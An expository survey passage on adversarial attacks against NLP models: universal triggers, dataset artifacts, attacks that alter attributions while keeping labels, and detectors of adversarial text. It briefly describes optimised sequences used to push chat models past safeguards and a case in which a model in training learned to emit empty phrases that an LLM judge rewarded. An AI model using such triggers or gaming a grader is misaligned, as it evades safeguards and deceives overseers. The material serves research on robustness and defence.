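On "when" questions, the optimised words added almost nothing to the attack when it was transferred to QANet, which chose the attacker's date 20.8% of the time with the full trigger and 19.2% of the time with the date alone. On BiDAF, the model they were optimised on, the words raised the success rate by 15 to 35 points.

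Wallace and colleagues also found a six-token trigger that made GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, produce racist text. They labelled 100 samples by hand and found an explicitly racist statement in 63% of them. The trigger had the same effect in 58% of samples from a larger version of GPT-2, which they had not used to search for the trigger. The trigger is nonsensical to a reader, so it reveals little about why the model responds to it, while the classification and question-answering triggers are easier to explain.

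### SNLI: words that give away the label

The obvious suspicion about "nobody" is that it appears mostly in contradictions in the training data. Wallace and colleagues checked this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) p(label) ) ]

A score of zero means the word carries no information about the label. With three equally common labels, a word that appears only in contradictions scores log 3, or about 1.10. Rare words could reach that score by chance, so the calculation first adds 100 to every count. After this adjustment, a word that appears 2,000 times, only in contradictions, scores about 1.01, while a word that appears four times, also only in contradictions, scores about 0.03.

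"Nobody" has the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in SNLI. All ten triggers listed for that label, including "sleeping", "cats" and "aliens", are above the 97th percentile. This alone does not prove that the association causes the errors, since the search might favour such words for another reason. Wallace and colleagues also put high-PMI words taken straight from the data in front of entailment hypotheses, without any gradient search. Decomposable Attention's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". An attacker who can count words in the training data can therefore find triggers without access to the model.

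These dataset artifacts come from the way people wrote the hypotheses. The quickest way to contradict a description of a boy in a large pool is to write that nobody is in a pool. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that every SNLI example containing "nobody is" has the label contradiction. Vague phrases such as "a human" and "is outside" point to entailment, because writers made true statements by replacing specific words with general ones. These habits let a model predict labels without the premise. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, but *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) cites an accuracy of 67% for a model that saw only the hypotheses, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) cites 57.7%.

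A trigger shows whether the model has learned a pattern that PMI finds in the data. The trigger search can also work when the data are private. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) started from a filler text and used gradients to turn it into text that made the model as confident as possible in a label. They then searched for triggers on these invented texts instead of real ones. On SNLI this again produced "nobody", which lowered ESIM's accuracy on entailment to 0.06%. When they invented only hypotheses, with no premises, the search still found triggers such as "zebras" and "cats", which lowered that accuracy to 0.5% and 0.69%.

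Singla and colleagues conclude that models represent their labels by dataset artifacts. Their evidence is weaker than their examples suggest. The sample words they list for SNLI are all above the 98th percentile of pointwise mutual information (PMI), but the average for all the words in the invented texts is only about the 68th to 71st percentile. Random words would average about the 50th.

### Why triggers rarely produce "entailment"

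A single word can make a model mislabel almost every entailment example as contradiction or neutral, but triggers aimed at producing entailment mostly fail. Models tend to predict entailment when a hypothesis shares most of its words with the premise, whatever the sentences mean. Wallace and colleagues suspect that this is why the entailment triggers fail, since a fixed word can't match every premise.

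Adding a word usually reduces the overlap. If five of a hypothesis's six words are in the premise, the overlap is 83%, and adding a word from outside the premise lowers it to 71%. The predictions fit this account. Decomposable Attention originally labelled 5.10% of the contradiction examples as entailment, and adding "joyously" reduced this to 0.03%. When the model stopped labelling an example as contradiction, it nearly always labelled it as neutral instead.

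The PMI figures are also consistent with this. Of the ten triggers listed for entailment, only five are above the 95th percentile, and "conspicuous" is at the 22nd. The search apparently found few single words that the model treats as strong signs of entailment. Singla and colleagues' data support this. Words from their invented contradictions, such as "nap", cut accuracy on entailment examples from 91% to between 2% and 9%, but words from their invented entailments cut accuracy on contradictions only from 79% to about 70%.

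On this account, the attack fails because the model has learned only a shortcut that the attack doesn't affect, although high accuracy under attack would normally suggest that it had understood the contradictions. Exposing the shortcut would require a different test, with hypotheses that reuse the premise's words but mean something different.

Longer triggers complicate the explanation. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) ran the original search with eight words instead of one. The resulting trigger, "human humans initiate accomplishment energies near objects near", cut ESIM's accuracy on contradictions from 79.83% to 23.02%. "Human", "near" and "objects" all have a high PMI with entailment, but Song and colleagues don't report which label the model chose instead. The original explanation still holds if it was neutral.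 If it was entailment, weak associations can add up to a strong one, and overlap isn't the only reason that single words fail.

### SQuAD: matching the type of answer

Word association explains much less on SQuAD. Wallace and colleagues computed the PMI between the type of question and the four words before and after each correct answer. Some trigger words scored highly, such as "because", which has the highest PMI of any word before the answer to a "why" question. Others never appear there, such as "how" before the answer to a "who" question.

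They then built triggers from high-PMI words, as they had for SNLI, and kept the best of 20 for each question type. With these triggers, BiDAF gave the attacker's answer to 29.1% of "when" questions and 19.9% of "where" questions, compared with 28.6% and 16.9% when the trigger was that answer alone. The success rate rose more for "who" questions, from 13.8% to 25.5%, and was zero for "why" questions.

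In a test that resembles input reduction, Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?", and ran the triggers again. BiDAF now gave the attacker's answer to all the "who", "when" and "where" questions and to 96.0% of the "why" questions. The model seems to select an answer of the right type (a person, a date, a place), and the trigger makes the candidate it contains score highest. The rest of the question protects the model, but only a little more than half the time.

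A shortened question has no single correct answer. Any person in the passage is a reasonable reply to "who?", so picking the name the attacker chose isn't strictly an error. Wallace and colleagues also don't report testing the shortened questions with only the chosen answer as the trigger. That test would have separated the effect of the trigger's other words from the effect of putting a name at the start of the passage.

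The triggers still succeeded on 40.8% to 49.2% of questions when the chosen answer was replaced with another of the same type, such as "jeff dean" for "donald trump", and the other words were kept. This supports the same diagnosis, because a trigger tied to one particular answer would have failed after the change. The result also agrees with Mudrakarta and colleagues' suspicion that their image model used words such as "how" and "many" to determine the type of answer.

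Word order matters more for some question types than for others. Shuffling the words around the answer reduced the average success rate from 42.9% to 34.8% on "where" questions, but from 31.6% to 1.7% on "why" questions. A place or a name is recognisable anywhere, but a reason probably needs a cue such as "because" close in front of it. That would also explain the failure of the "why" trigger built from high-PMI words, in which five other words separated "because" from the answer.

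### Unnatural phrases and uneven transfer

Real users don't write "zoning tapping fiennes", and a simple filter could catch it. According to Song and colleagues, its words appear an average of 14 times in the training data, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. To produce more natural triggers, their method uses a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase, and uses the gradient to adjust those numbers instead of the words. Its eight-word triggers cut an LSTM's accuracy on negative reviews from 82.57% to 8.55%, while the original method cut it to 2.85%. People judged 44.27% of the new attack texts natural, compared with 22.84% of the old ones and 83.11% of real texts.

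Natural phrases are weaker evidence that a model has been misled, because their meaning can change the correct answer. One SNLI trigger, which mentions women taking a photo last month, lowers accuracy on entailment examples to zero. But a hypothesis that adds a claim about a photo no longer follows from the premise, so "neutral" may well be the right label. Nonsense triggers are easier to detect but less likely to change the correct answer.

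Triggers also overfit to the model used to generate them. When Wallace and colleagues removed some of the words from the "why" trigger, its success rate on the ELMo model rose from 49.7% to 72.9%, so those words had helped only against BiDAF. They found the best shortened version by querying the ELMo model, which an attacker without access to it could not do. Optimising against two copies of BiDAF at once improved transfer in seven of nine cases on "who", "when" and "where" questions, but didn't help on "why".

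Attackers use similar optimised sequences to try to get chat models to bypass their safeguards. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that these triggers transferred inconsistently among 13 open models. A trigger that fails on a second model may be fitted too closely to the first, so its failure doesn't show that the second model lacks the fault.

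### Later audits of data and classifiers

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds a control that the original sentiment experiment lacked, a search that draws words at random and keeps those that most damage the model. This search was nearly as effective as the gradient search, so an attacker who can query a weak classifier often enough hardly needs its gradients. On positive reviews, the gradient search's triggers cut accuracy from 91.0% to 8.6%, and the random search's cut it to 11.3%. The gap was wider on negative reviews, where accuracy fell from 89.3% to 9.3% with the gradient search and 20.3% with the random search.

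Excluding very common words, the three most frequent words in negative reviews were "bad", "much" and "characters", and they only cut accuracy on positive reviews to 38.1%. Frequency is a poor way to choose trigger words because a frequent word can appear equally often under both labels, which PMI corrects for.

Unlike the original experiment, this one allowed openly negative words, and one of its triggers is "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A reader might reasonably hesitate over a favourable review that began with that phrase, so some of the lost accuracy is a sensible response to contradictory text. Training on the triggers as a defence raised accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%, but a model that learns to disregard such phrases may also miss real criticism.

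The clearest recent case of a universal trigger comes from models that grade other models. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that decide whether a response is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. They noticed that a judge could be fooled when a model in training began to produce only empty opening phrases and its judge kept rewarding them. They then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten responses that contained no answer. A reader would mark all of these responses wrong, but on average Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of them as correct, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%.

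Zhao and colleagues also looked for the cause by changing the judge's prompt. When they removed the question and left only the response and the reference answer, the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the question can't be the only cause.

Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter judge worked better. Its training data included 20,000 added opening sentences from real solutions, labelled as incorrect, and it accepted 0.1% of the empty responses. None of the test phrases were in the added data, so this is stronger evidence than retraining on AddSent examples and testing on more of them. Still, the training and test phrases are similar in kind.

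Triggers and PMI show which words a model relies on, but not how it processes them. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) investigated this with film reviews in which actors' names served as shortcuts with a known effect on the label. It traced the effect to particular attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. These heads push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review, which may explain why one word at the start of a text can outweigh everything after it. Switching off these heads reduced the model's reliance on the names.

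## Attacks that change the explanation and leave the prediction

An attacker can change a model's explanation without changing its answer, whereas universal triggers, synonym swaps and distracting sentences usually serve to change the answer. The attacker swaps a few words, keeping the text's meaning and the classifier's label the same, so that the attribution highlights different words. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, note that this manipulation may be especially hard to detect because the label stays the same. For example, a doctor who checks the highlighted words before trusting a label would see a different justification for the same decision.

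Researchers have mostly used these attacks to test attribution methods. They reason that if the input's meaning and the predicted label stay the same, a reliable explanation should too. That depends on whether the model reached the label in the same way both times, which can't be determined from the label.

### Moving the attribution as far as possible

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, state the attack as an optimisation. Let s be the original text, s′ the altered text, F(s) the predicted label and A(s) the list of attribution scores. The attacker solves

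maximise over s′: d(A(s′), A(s)) subject to F(s′) = F(s)

where d is a distance between two lists of scores. To keep s′ close to s in meaning, the search filters synonyms much as TextFooler does and limits the share of words it may replace. But TextFooler needs F(s′) ≠ F(s) and ignores A.

The distance usually comes from a correlation. Pearson's coefficient compares the scores themselves, while Spearman's compares only the order of the words. If n words change rank by D₁, …, Dₙ places, Spearman's coefficient is

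1 − 6 × (D₁² + … + Dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation coefficient is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (Tang, Chen and Ji, 2022) gives an example in which the order of importance of four words changes from "love, classical, I, music" to "classical, music, love, I". "Love" and "music" each move two places and the other two words each move one, so the squares of these distances add up to 10 and the coefficient is 1 − 60/60 = 0.

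Another measure is the overlap between the most important words before and after the attack. In this example, one of the top two words stays in the top two, an overlap of 50%. The top halves of two unrelated rankings also overlap by 50% on average, so this result is not evidence of partial agreement.

### How far attributions move

Sinha and colleagues' attack, ExplainFooler, ranks words and finds synonyms much as TextFooler does, but keeps the replacement that changes the explanation most without changing the label. They tested it on integrated gradients and LIME with DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), RoBERTa, and a BERT model they had trained on TextFooler's adversarial examples. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the original and altered attributions for integrated gradients on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

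| Model | Chosen swaps, up to 10% of words | Random swaps, up to 10% | Chosen swaps, 40–50% of words | Random swaps, 40–50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| BERT with adversarial training | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Sinha and colleagues emphasise that the correlation drops by over 20% when less than 10% of the words change, but choosing at random among the allowed swaps lowers it by about as much. In all three models, random swaps produce more than half of the drop in the first column. The search has even less effect on the overlap of the top half of the words. For DistilBERT, when up to 10% of the words change, this overlap is 0.77 with chosen swaps and 0.81 with random ones. Unrelated rankings would score about 0.5.

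The adversarially trained model had the least stable attributions, so training a model to keep its label under attack evidently doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. But Sinha and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary BERT, so the table can't show whether the training made the attributions less stable.

The results for LIME look similar but are harder to trust. For LIME on SST-2, the paper prints identical numbers in its tables of rank correlations and top-word overlaps, so at least one set must be wrong. LIME's scores also vary somewhat between runs on the same sentence, because LIME computes them from randomly altered copies of it.

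Ivankay and colleagues' attack, TextExplanationFooler, ranks words by how much masking each one changes the attribution, then replaces words with synonyms. They tested it on five datasets and six architectures, using gradient size, integrated gradients and attention weights as the explanations, and it beat random swaps throughout. The choice of synonym mattered more than the choice of word to replace. Ranking the words at random weakened the attack only slightly, but choosing the synonyms at random made it little better than a fully random attack.

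The altered texts also transferred to other models and explanation methods. Ivankay and colleagues compiled a list of common replacements, such as "decent" for "good", that shifted attributions without querying the model. But the list also replaces "oil" with "tar" and "Reuters" with "Goldman". In one example, the attack replaces "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton" in a news story, and the Pearson correlation falls to −0.07 while confidence in the label "world" falls only from 0.99 to 0.97. The story is now about a different politician, so a changed explanation is less surprising than it would be after a true synonym.

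### Misspelling the most important word

Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) report the highest success rate in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, where they disturbed the explanation for 86% of the sentences they tested. They applied four kinds of change to the 872 validation sentences of SST-2 and used integrated gradients to explain RoBERTa's predictions. An attack succeeded if the predicted label stayed the same and the similarity between the explanation scores before and after the change fell below a threshold.

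| Change | Average number of words changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 67.1% |
| Different inflection | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32.1% |

The misspelling attack targets the word with the highest attribution. For example, it changes "astounding" to "astoumding" in a sentence that praises a film's acting and music. Since "astoumding" is not a normal word, the model probably has to rely on the rest of the sentence, so an accurate attribution should move. Atmakuri and colleagues themselves suggest that the scores spread to other words for this reason.

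Deletion instead removes the words with the lowest scores. Deleting one changed the explanation enough to count as a success for only 7% of sentences. Both the 86% and the 7% are roughly what one would expect if the attributions were fairly accurate. Inflection is a better test of stability because changing a verb's tense or a noun's number usually doesn't affect the word's contribution to the sentiment, so its 39.5% is harder to reconcile with accurate attributions.

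### Lipschitz continuity

A fair measure should also take account of how much the text changed. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, base one on Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz continuous if some number K limits how fast it can change, so that moving the input by a distance δ never moves the output by more than Kδ. Their constant for a text s is

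k(s) = max over s′ near s: d(A(s′), A(s)) / dₛ(s′, s)

where dₛ is the distance between the texts and s′ must keep the label. A high k means that a small change in the text can move the attribution a long way.

In one of the paper's examples, a classifier labels "press the delete key" negative with 99% confidence. Changing "press" to "hit" lowers the confidence to 95%, and the attributions for the two texts have a Pearson correlation of −0.05. The attribution distance is half of 1 minus the correlation, here 0.525. A sentence encoder gives the two texts a similarity of 0.98, so the text distance is 0.02 and the ratio of attribution distance to text distance is about 26. The published value is 30, and rounding can explain the difference. (The printed formula also halves the text distance, which would roughly double these ratios, but the published examples fit the formula without that halving.)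 TextExplanationFooler's version, "newspaper the delete key", has a correlation of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.8, so its ratio is only 1.

The constant correctly ranks "hit" as the more worrying case. But it would double if the encoder gave a similarity of 0.99 instead of 0.98. The sentence is also so short that one word's score can dominate the correlation.

Their attack, TransformerExplanationAttack, masks the important words and replaces them using a language model. On most combinations of model, dataset and attribution method, it produced higher constants and more fluent texts than TextExplanationFooler. Masking, which BERT-ATTACK avoids, can change the meaning. In a news story about American football, the attack changes "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" to "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers". The label remains "sports" and the correlation falls to 0.02. But "playoffs" and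 "steelers" are much stronger evidence for that label than "week" and "streak", so a sound attribution should give them more credit.

### One sentence, three swaps

An example from Sinha and colleagues shows that the confidence and the explanation can change at different rates. They measure the explanation by its centre, the average word position weighted by each word's score. The last column gives the distance from the original centre, in word positions.

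| Sentence | Confidence in "negative" | Distance of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| a sometimes tedious film | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| a sometimes exasperating film | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| a sometimes exasperating flick | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| a occasionally exasperating flick | 0.57 | 0.95 |

Changing "tedious" to "exasperating" replaces one complaint with another. The model's confidence hardly changes, but the centre of the explanation shifts by most of a word. Of the three swaps, this one looks most like a fault in the explanation.

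Replacing "film" with "flick" lowers the model's confidence by 0.11, even though the change should make almost no difference to how a reader judges the sentiment.

The last swap, "sometimes" to "occasionally", makes the sentence ungrammatical and lowers the confidence by another 0.29, but moves the centre by only 0.03. The label is still "negative", so the attack counts as a success, but the model is now close to predicting "positive". If integrated gradients explains this confidence, completeness requires the scores to add up to 0.41 less than before, so at least some of them must change. They could all shrink in proportion and keep their order, but they need not change so evenly.

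The centre is also a crude measure, because scores on both sides of it can change without moving it. The small shift after the last swap therefore doesn't mean that the attribution stayed the same.

### Has the explanation failed, or has the model changed?

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) criticise ExplainFooler for assuming that a model which keeps its label has kept its reasoning. They note that with two labels, even a model that reasoned at random would give the same label half the time. In another of their experiments, a BERT model kept its answer in 64.0% of cases after they deleted the question. The models that Mudrakarta and colleagues tested with empty questions also often kept their answers.

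A linear classifier makes the objection concrete, because its word weights are a complete and exact explanation. Suppose an invented classifier adds up the weights of the words and calls a text negative if the total is below zero:

| Original word | Weight | Replacement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| sometimes | −0.5 | occasionally | −0.3 |
| tedious | −3.0 | exasperating | −0.4 |
| film | −0.2 | flick | −1.2 |

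The totals are −3.7 and −1.9, so the classifier labels both versions negative. The most important word changes from "tedious" to "flick", and the Spearman correlation across the three positions is −0.5. By the usual test this explanation is very fragile, although it describes the classifier perfectly both times. The fault is in the classifier, which should not treat "flick" as a negative word.

Ivankay and colleagues conclude from TextExplanationFooler's results that the explanations lack faithfulness. The linear case shows that this conclusion also assumes the model used the two texts in the same way. But if critics could always attribute a changed explanation to a change in how the model used the text, no stability test could count against an explanation. Settling the dispute requires evidence about the model that doesn't come from the explanation being tested.

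### Sensitivity and stability

*On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) sets a stricter condition on the model. Its stability test replaces a limited number of words with synonyms and requires the model's output score, not only its label, to stay within a set margin. This requirement would probably exclude the last version of the film sentence. Among the versions that meet it, the test searches for the one that most changes the explanation's ranking of the words, then reports the Spearman correlation between the original and new rankings.

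Their sensitivity test starts from the idea that a small change to a truly important word should be enough to change the prediction. It takes the words that an explanation ranks highest and finds the smallest change δ to their embeddings that gives a different label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(e(x) + δ) ≠ y

Here e(x) is the list of embeddings, y is the original label, and δ is zero for all other words. A smaller value suggests that the explanation highlights the right words. For BERT on SST-2, the table compares both tests with a removal test, which measures how much the model's score drops without the top words.

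| Explanation | Removal (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.458 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.604 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.729 |
| Gradient norm | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.850 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.853 |
| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.853 | −0.343 |

VaPGD, Yin and colleagues' own method, moves the word embeddings in several small steps that lower the model's score and records how far each one moved. It does best on sensitivity and stability, but the sensitivity test uses the same kind of stepwise attack. Ju and colleagues showed that such a resemblance can change the ranking, since they could make any of three attribution methods come out best by changing how a removal test altered the words.

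LIME finds the words whose removal matters most, but its ranking is much less stable, with stability falling to 0.002 on Yelp reviews. All the methods explain the same model, so the wide spread in stability suggests that some of the change in rankings comes from the methods. This evidence is not conclusive, because the search picks a different altered text for each method and the methods measure different things. Stability alone also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since one that always ranked words from left to right would be perfectly stable. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that low stability may come from either the model or the method.

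Even a tight limit on how much the output can change may not show whether the model still uses the same evidence. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 through four word changes, while DistilBERT's fell from 0.97 to 0.82, but the two models' attributions changed by about the same amount. RoBERTa may have used the same evidence throughout, or it may have switched to other evidence that supported the prediction equally well.

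### Evidence that could separate the two

Tang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the explanation method by adding random noise to the model's output probabilities while keeping the text unchanged. They tested LIME and two methods based on Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of words. The ranking of words by importance hardly changed under this noise, but it changed clearly when they added noise to the word embeddings instead. They conclude that fragile explanations probably come mainly from the model.

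The test may not fully support the conclusion. LIME's linear fit tends to average out random noise, but it doesn't average out the single worst change, which is what an attacker picks. The experiment also doesn't cover gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients.

A more direct test would check both explanations against the model's behaviour. If the attribution for the altered film sentence now gives "flick" the highest score, one can replace "flick" with several neutral words in that sentence, do the same to "film" in the original, and compare the effects on the model's confidence. If replacing "flick" changes the confidence and replacing "film" doesn't, the change in the explanation reflects a real change in the model's behaviour. If neither replacement has an effect, the new explanation is wrong. The replacements should keep the sentence fluent, because deleting words would again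 give the model unfamiliar input.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured how six kinds of altered input affected the internal states of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. The changes had distinguishable effects that measures of the output did not fully capture. This supports Ju and colleagues' premise that similar outputs can come from different processing. But the altered inputs included corrupted text and shuffled tokens, which are harsher than a careful synonym swap. A change in the internal states also need not change which words the model relies on.

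Researchers can also test attributions on models whose decision rules they already know, such as a linear classifier or a network trained to rely on a planted word. If the planted word remains in the text after an attack and still decides the label, an attribution that shifts to other words is wrong.

A model's developer could also make its explanations misleading. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, 2020) found that people can train models to make gradient-based analysis misleading, although integrated gradients was the most resilient of the saliency methods they tested.

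### Larger models

The classifiers that Sinha, Ivankay, Atmakuri and their colleagues attacked have at most about 125 million parameters. Work on larger models has mostly measured how attributions respond to ordinary rewording or to attacks on the prediction. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) introduces an attribution method for models that generate text one token at a time. It compares the attributions for active and passive versions of a sentence on Phi-3 medium, and reports that HETA gives the most consistent rankings. This is a useful check, but nobody chose these rewordings for their effect on the attributions, so it gives little evidence about the worst case. The paper also checks the highlighted tokens against annotations by GPT-4o and GPT-5, which measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

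*Decomposed Trust* (2025) measures how much each layer's attribution in a language model shifts between clean and adversarial inputs. It interprets a large shift as a sign that the layer affects the model's robustness, not as a fault of the attribution. Detectors of adversarial text rely on a similar interpretation when they use unusual word importance as a sign of attack.

That reading is plausible for current models too, because small edits still change their behaviour. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changing individual words in the prompts or adding context reduced Claude Opus 4.5's performance about as much as that of open-weight models. If swapping a word can change whether a model answers correctly, it can presumably also change how the model reaches an answer that stays the same.

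Attacks on explanations have spread to models that combine images and text. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports input changes too small to notice that alter the explanations of such models but not their predictions. The changes work across several architectures and explanation methods, so the attack doesn't depend on a quirk of one attribution formula. This result doesn't settle whether the explanations failed or the models processed the altered inputs differently.

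Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual tests of attribution largely ignore differences in the model's output. They propose a new definition of similar inputs and a metric meant to expose weaknesses in the attribution method rather than in the network. Their proposal addresses the same gap as Yin and colleagues' limit on the output score and has the same difficulty with a model like RoBERTa, whose confidence can stay at 0.98 whichever words it relies on.

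## Detecting adversarial text from word importance

If an attack changes which words a model relies on, a defender can look for that change. Several detectors compute word importance for each incoming text and flag unusual patterns. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tried this on images. They used integrated gradients to find the pixels that contributed most to a label, then blanked them out. The label often changed for adversarial images but usually stayed the same for unaltered ones. They argue that a barely visible change can overturn a decision only through a few features with very high attribution, so removing those features usually changes the wrong label.

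*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares three detectors of adversarial text. Word-level differential reaction (WDR) uses only the classifier's outputs. It uses leave-one-out to measure how much each word affects the logits, which are the classifier's scores before it converts them to probabilities. A second classifier then learns to judge from these changes whether the whole text is adversarial. Attacks tend to introduce rare words, so FGWS replaces rare words with more common synonyms and checks whether the classifier's confidence drops. GradMask uses gradients to choose which tokens to hide, then measures the change in confidence.

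### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measure how far the model's internal representation of a text moves when a word disappears. Their detector has four steps:

1. Average the victim model's final-layer states over all the tokens. This gives the sentence embedding e.
2. Score each word by the gradient norm of the loss, using the model's own prediction as the label, and pick the 20 highest-scoring words.
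3. Mask one of these words, compute the new sentence embedding eₖ, and restore the word. Repeat this for all 20. The sensitivity of word k is the cosine distance sₖ = 1 − (e·eₖ) / (‖e‖ ‖eₖ‖).
4. List each word's sensitivity and importance in the order of the text, with zeros for words outside the top 20. A small recurrent network reads the list and labels the text benign or adversarial.

In an invented example with two-number embeddings, masking a word changes the sentence's embedding from (3, 4) to (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so the sensitivity is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04.

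Tuck and Verma tested the detector on IMDB, AG News and Yelp. They attacked two models, RoBERTa (125 million parameters) and DeBERTa (184 million), with TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and DeepWordBug, which misspells words. For each of the 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack, they used 5,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing, half of them adversarial. They kept only attacks that had fooled the model.

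They compared four ways of choosing the words: the gradient, random choice, attention rollout (which combines attention weights across layers) and Grad-SAM (which multiplies attention weights by their gradients). They also ran two earlier detectors, *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and one that measures how sharply the loss can rise around a text. For each attack, the table shows their reported accuracy averaged over the six combinations of dataset and victim model, where guessing would score 50%.

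| Detector | BERT-ATTACK | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, random words | 71.0% | 78.3% | 83.4% |
| GPS, attention rollout | 72.5% | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| GPS, Grad-SAM | 79.6% | 85.1% | 89.3% |
| GPS, gradient | 83.2% | 89.4% | 92.9% |
| TextShield | 81.0% | 86.1% | 85.4% |
| Loss sharpness | 85.1% | 87.0% | 84.9% |

Tuck and Verma say GPS achieves over 85% accuracy. With gradient ranking, it averaged 88.5%, but its accuracy was 85% or lower in five of the 18 combinations, all involving BERT-ATTACK. The lowest accuracy, 75.5%, was on IMDB with DeBERTa.

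When TextFooler attacked RoBERTa on AG News, GPS detected adversarial texts with 88.7% accuracy if it ranked words by gradient, 79.6% if it ranked them by attention, and 77.5% if it chose words at random. TextShield scored 89.3%, but on 1,000 test texts that is a lead of only six texts over GPS with gradient ranking.

### What the ranking adds

Choosing words by importance rather than at random makes almost no difference to the instability that GPS is meant to detect. Masking a word selected by gradient moved the sentence embedding by an average of 0.028 in adversarial texts and 0.014 in unaltered ones. With random words, the averages were 0.026 and 0.013. The ratio of adversarial to benign sensitivity, averaged over the experiments, was 1.93 with gradient selection and 1.88 with random words.

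These averages mix altered and unaltered words, so they can't establish Tuck and Verma's claim that the altered words themselves are unusually sensitive compared with naturally important words. The random result suggests that the representation of the whole text is less stable. On IMDB, where reviews average over 200 words, 20 random words would miss most of the alterations, yet the random version still detected DeepWordBug with about 93% accuracy. Random choice is a weaker control on AG News, where 20 words are nearly half of an average text.

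One likely reason for the instability is that many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the altered text just past the boundary between two labels. Another small change can then have a large effect. An unaltered text near the boundary might look just as unstable, but Tuck and Verma didn't compare adversarial texts with unaltered ones for which the victim model's predictions were equally uncertain.

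Ranking does improve the final detector, by about 11 points on average over random words. But the random version of GPS also has less information. It gives every chosen word an importance of 1, so the recurrent network learns nothing from the importance scores. In the gradient version, these scores reveal something about the victim's confidence. For a classifier with two labels, let p be its confidence in the predicted label and z = log(p / (1 − p)). The size of the loss gradient at word i is

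(1 − p) × ‖∂z/∂eᵢ‖

where eᵢ is the word's embedding. At a confidence of 0.99 the first factor is 0.01, and at 0.60 it is 0.40. If z is equally sensitive to the words in both texts, every word in the less certain text gets a score 40 times as high. A network that reads these scores can detect that the victim is unsure, whichever words it looks at.

Some of the 11 points may therefore come from the scores themselves, not from a better choice of words. Feeding in the gradient scores of randomly chosen words would separate the two effects, but Tuck and Verma don't report that test or how well the victim's confidence would do by itself.

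Their results with integrated gradients fit this explanation. On AG News with RoBERTa and TextFooler, integrated gradients gave a detection accuracy of 79.8% to 82.3%, depending on the number of steps in the integral, while the plain gradient gave 88.7%. The flat slope that integrated gradients corrects for may help a detector recognize genuine text.

The gradient also appears to rank the words changed by an attack highly. When an attack on Yelp had changed one to six words, the gradient's top 20 included over 80% of them. Tuck and Verma compared the quality of each ranking with the accuracy of the detector that used it. The Spearman correlation was 0.90 on AG News and 0.72 on Yelp, but 0.26 on IMDB, where it was not statistically significant. For DeepWordBug it was −0.10. Each figure covers 24 results from the same four ranking methods, so a high correlation may largely mean that the gradient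 did best on both measures.

The number of masked words has little effect on detection performance. In tests with BERT-ATTACK and RoBERTa, masking five words gave over 98% of the performance of masking 50. Masking fewer words saves time, since the victim model has to process the text again for each one.

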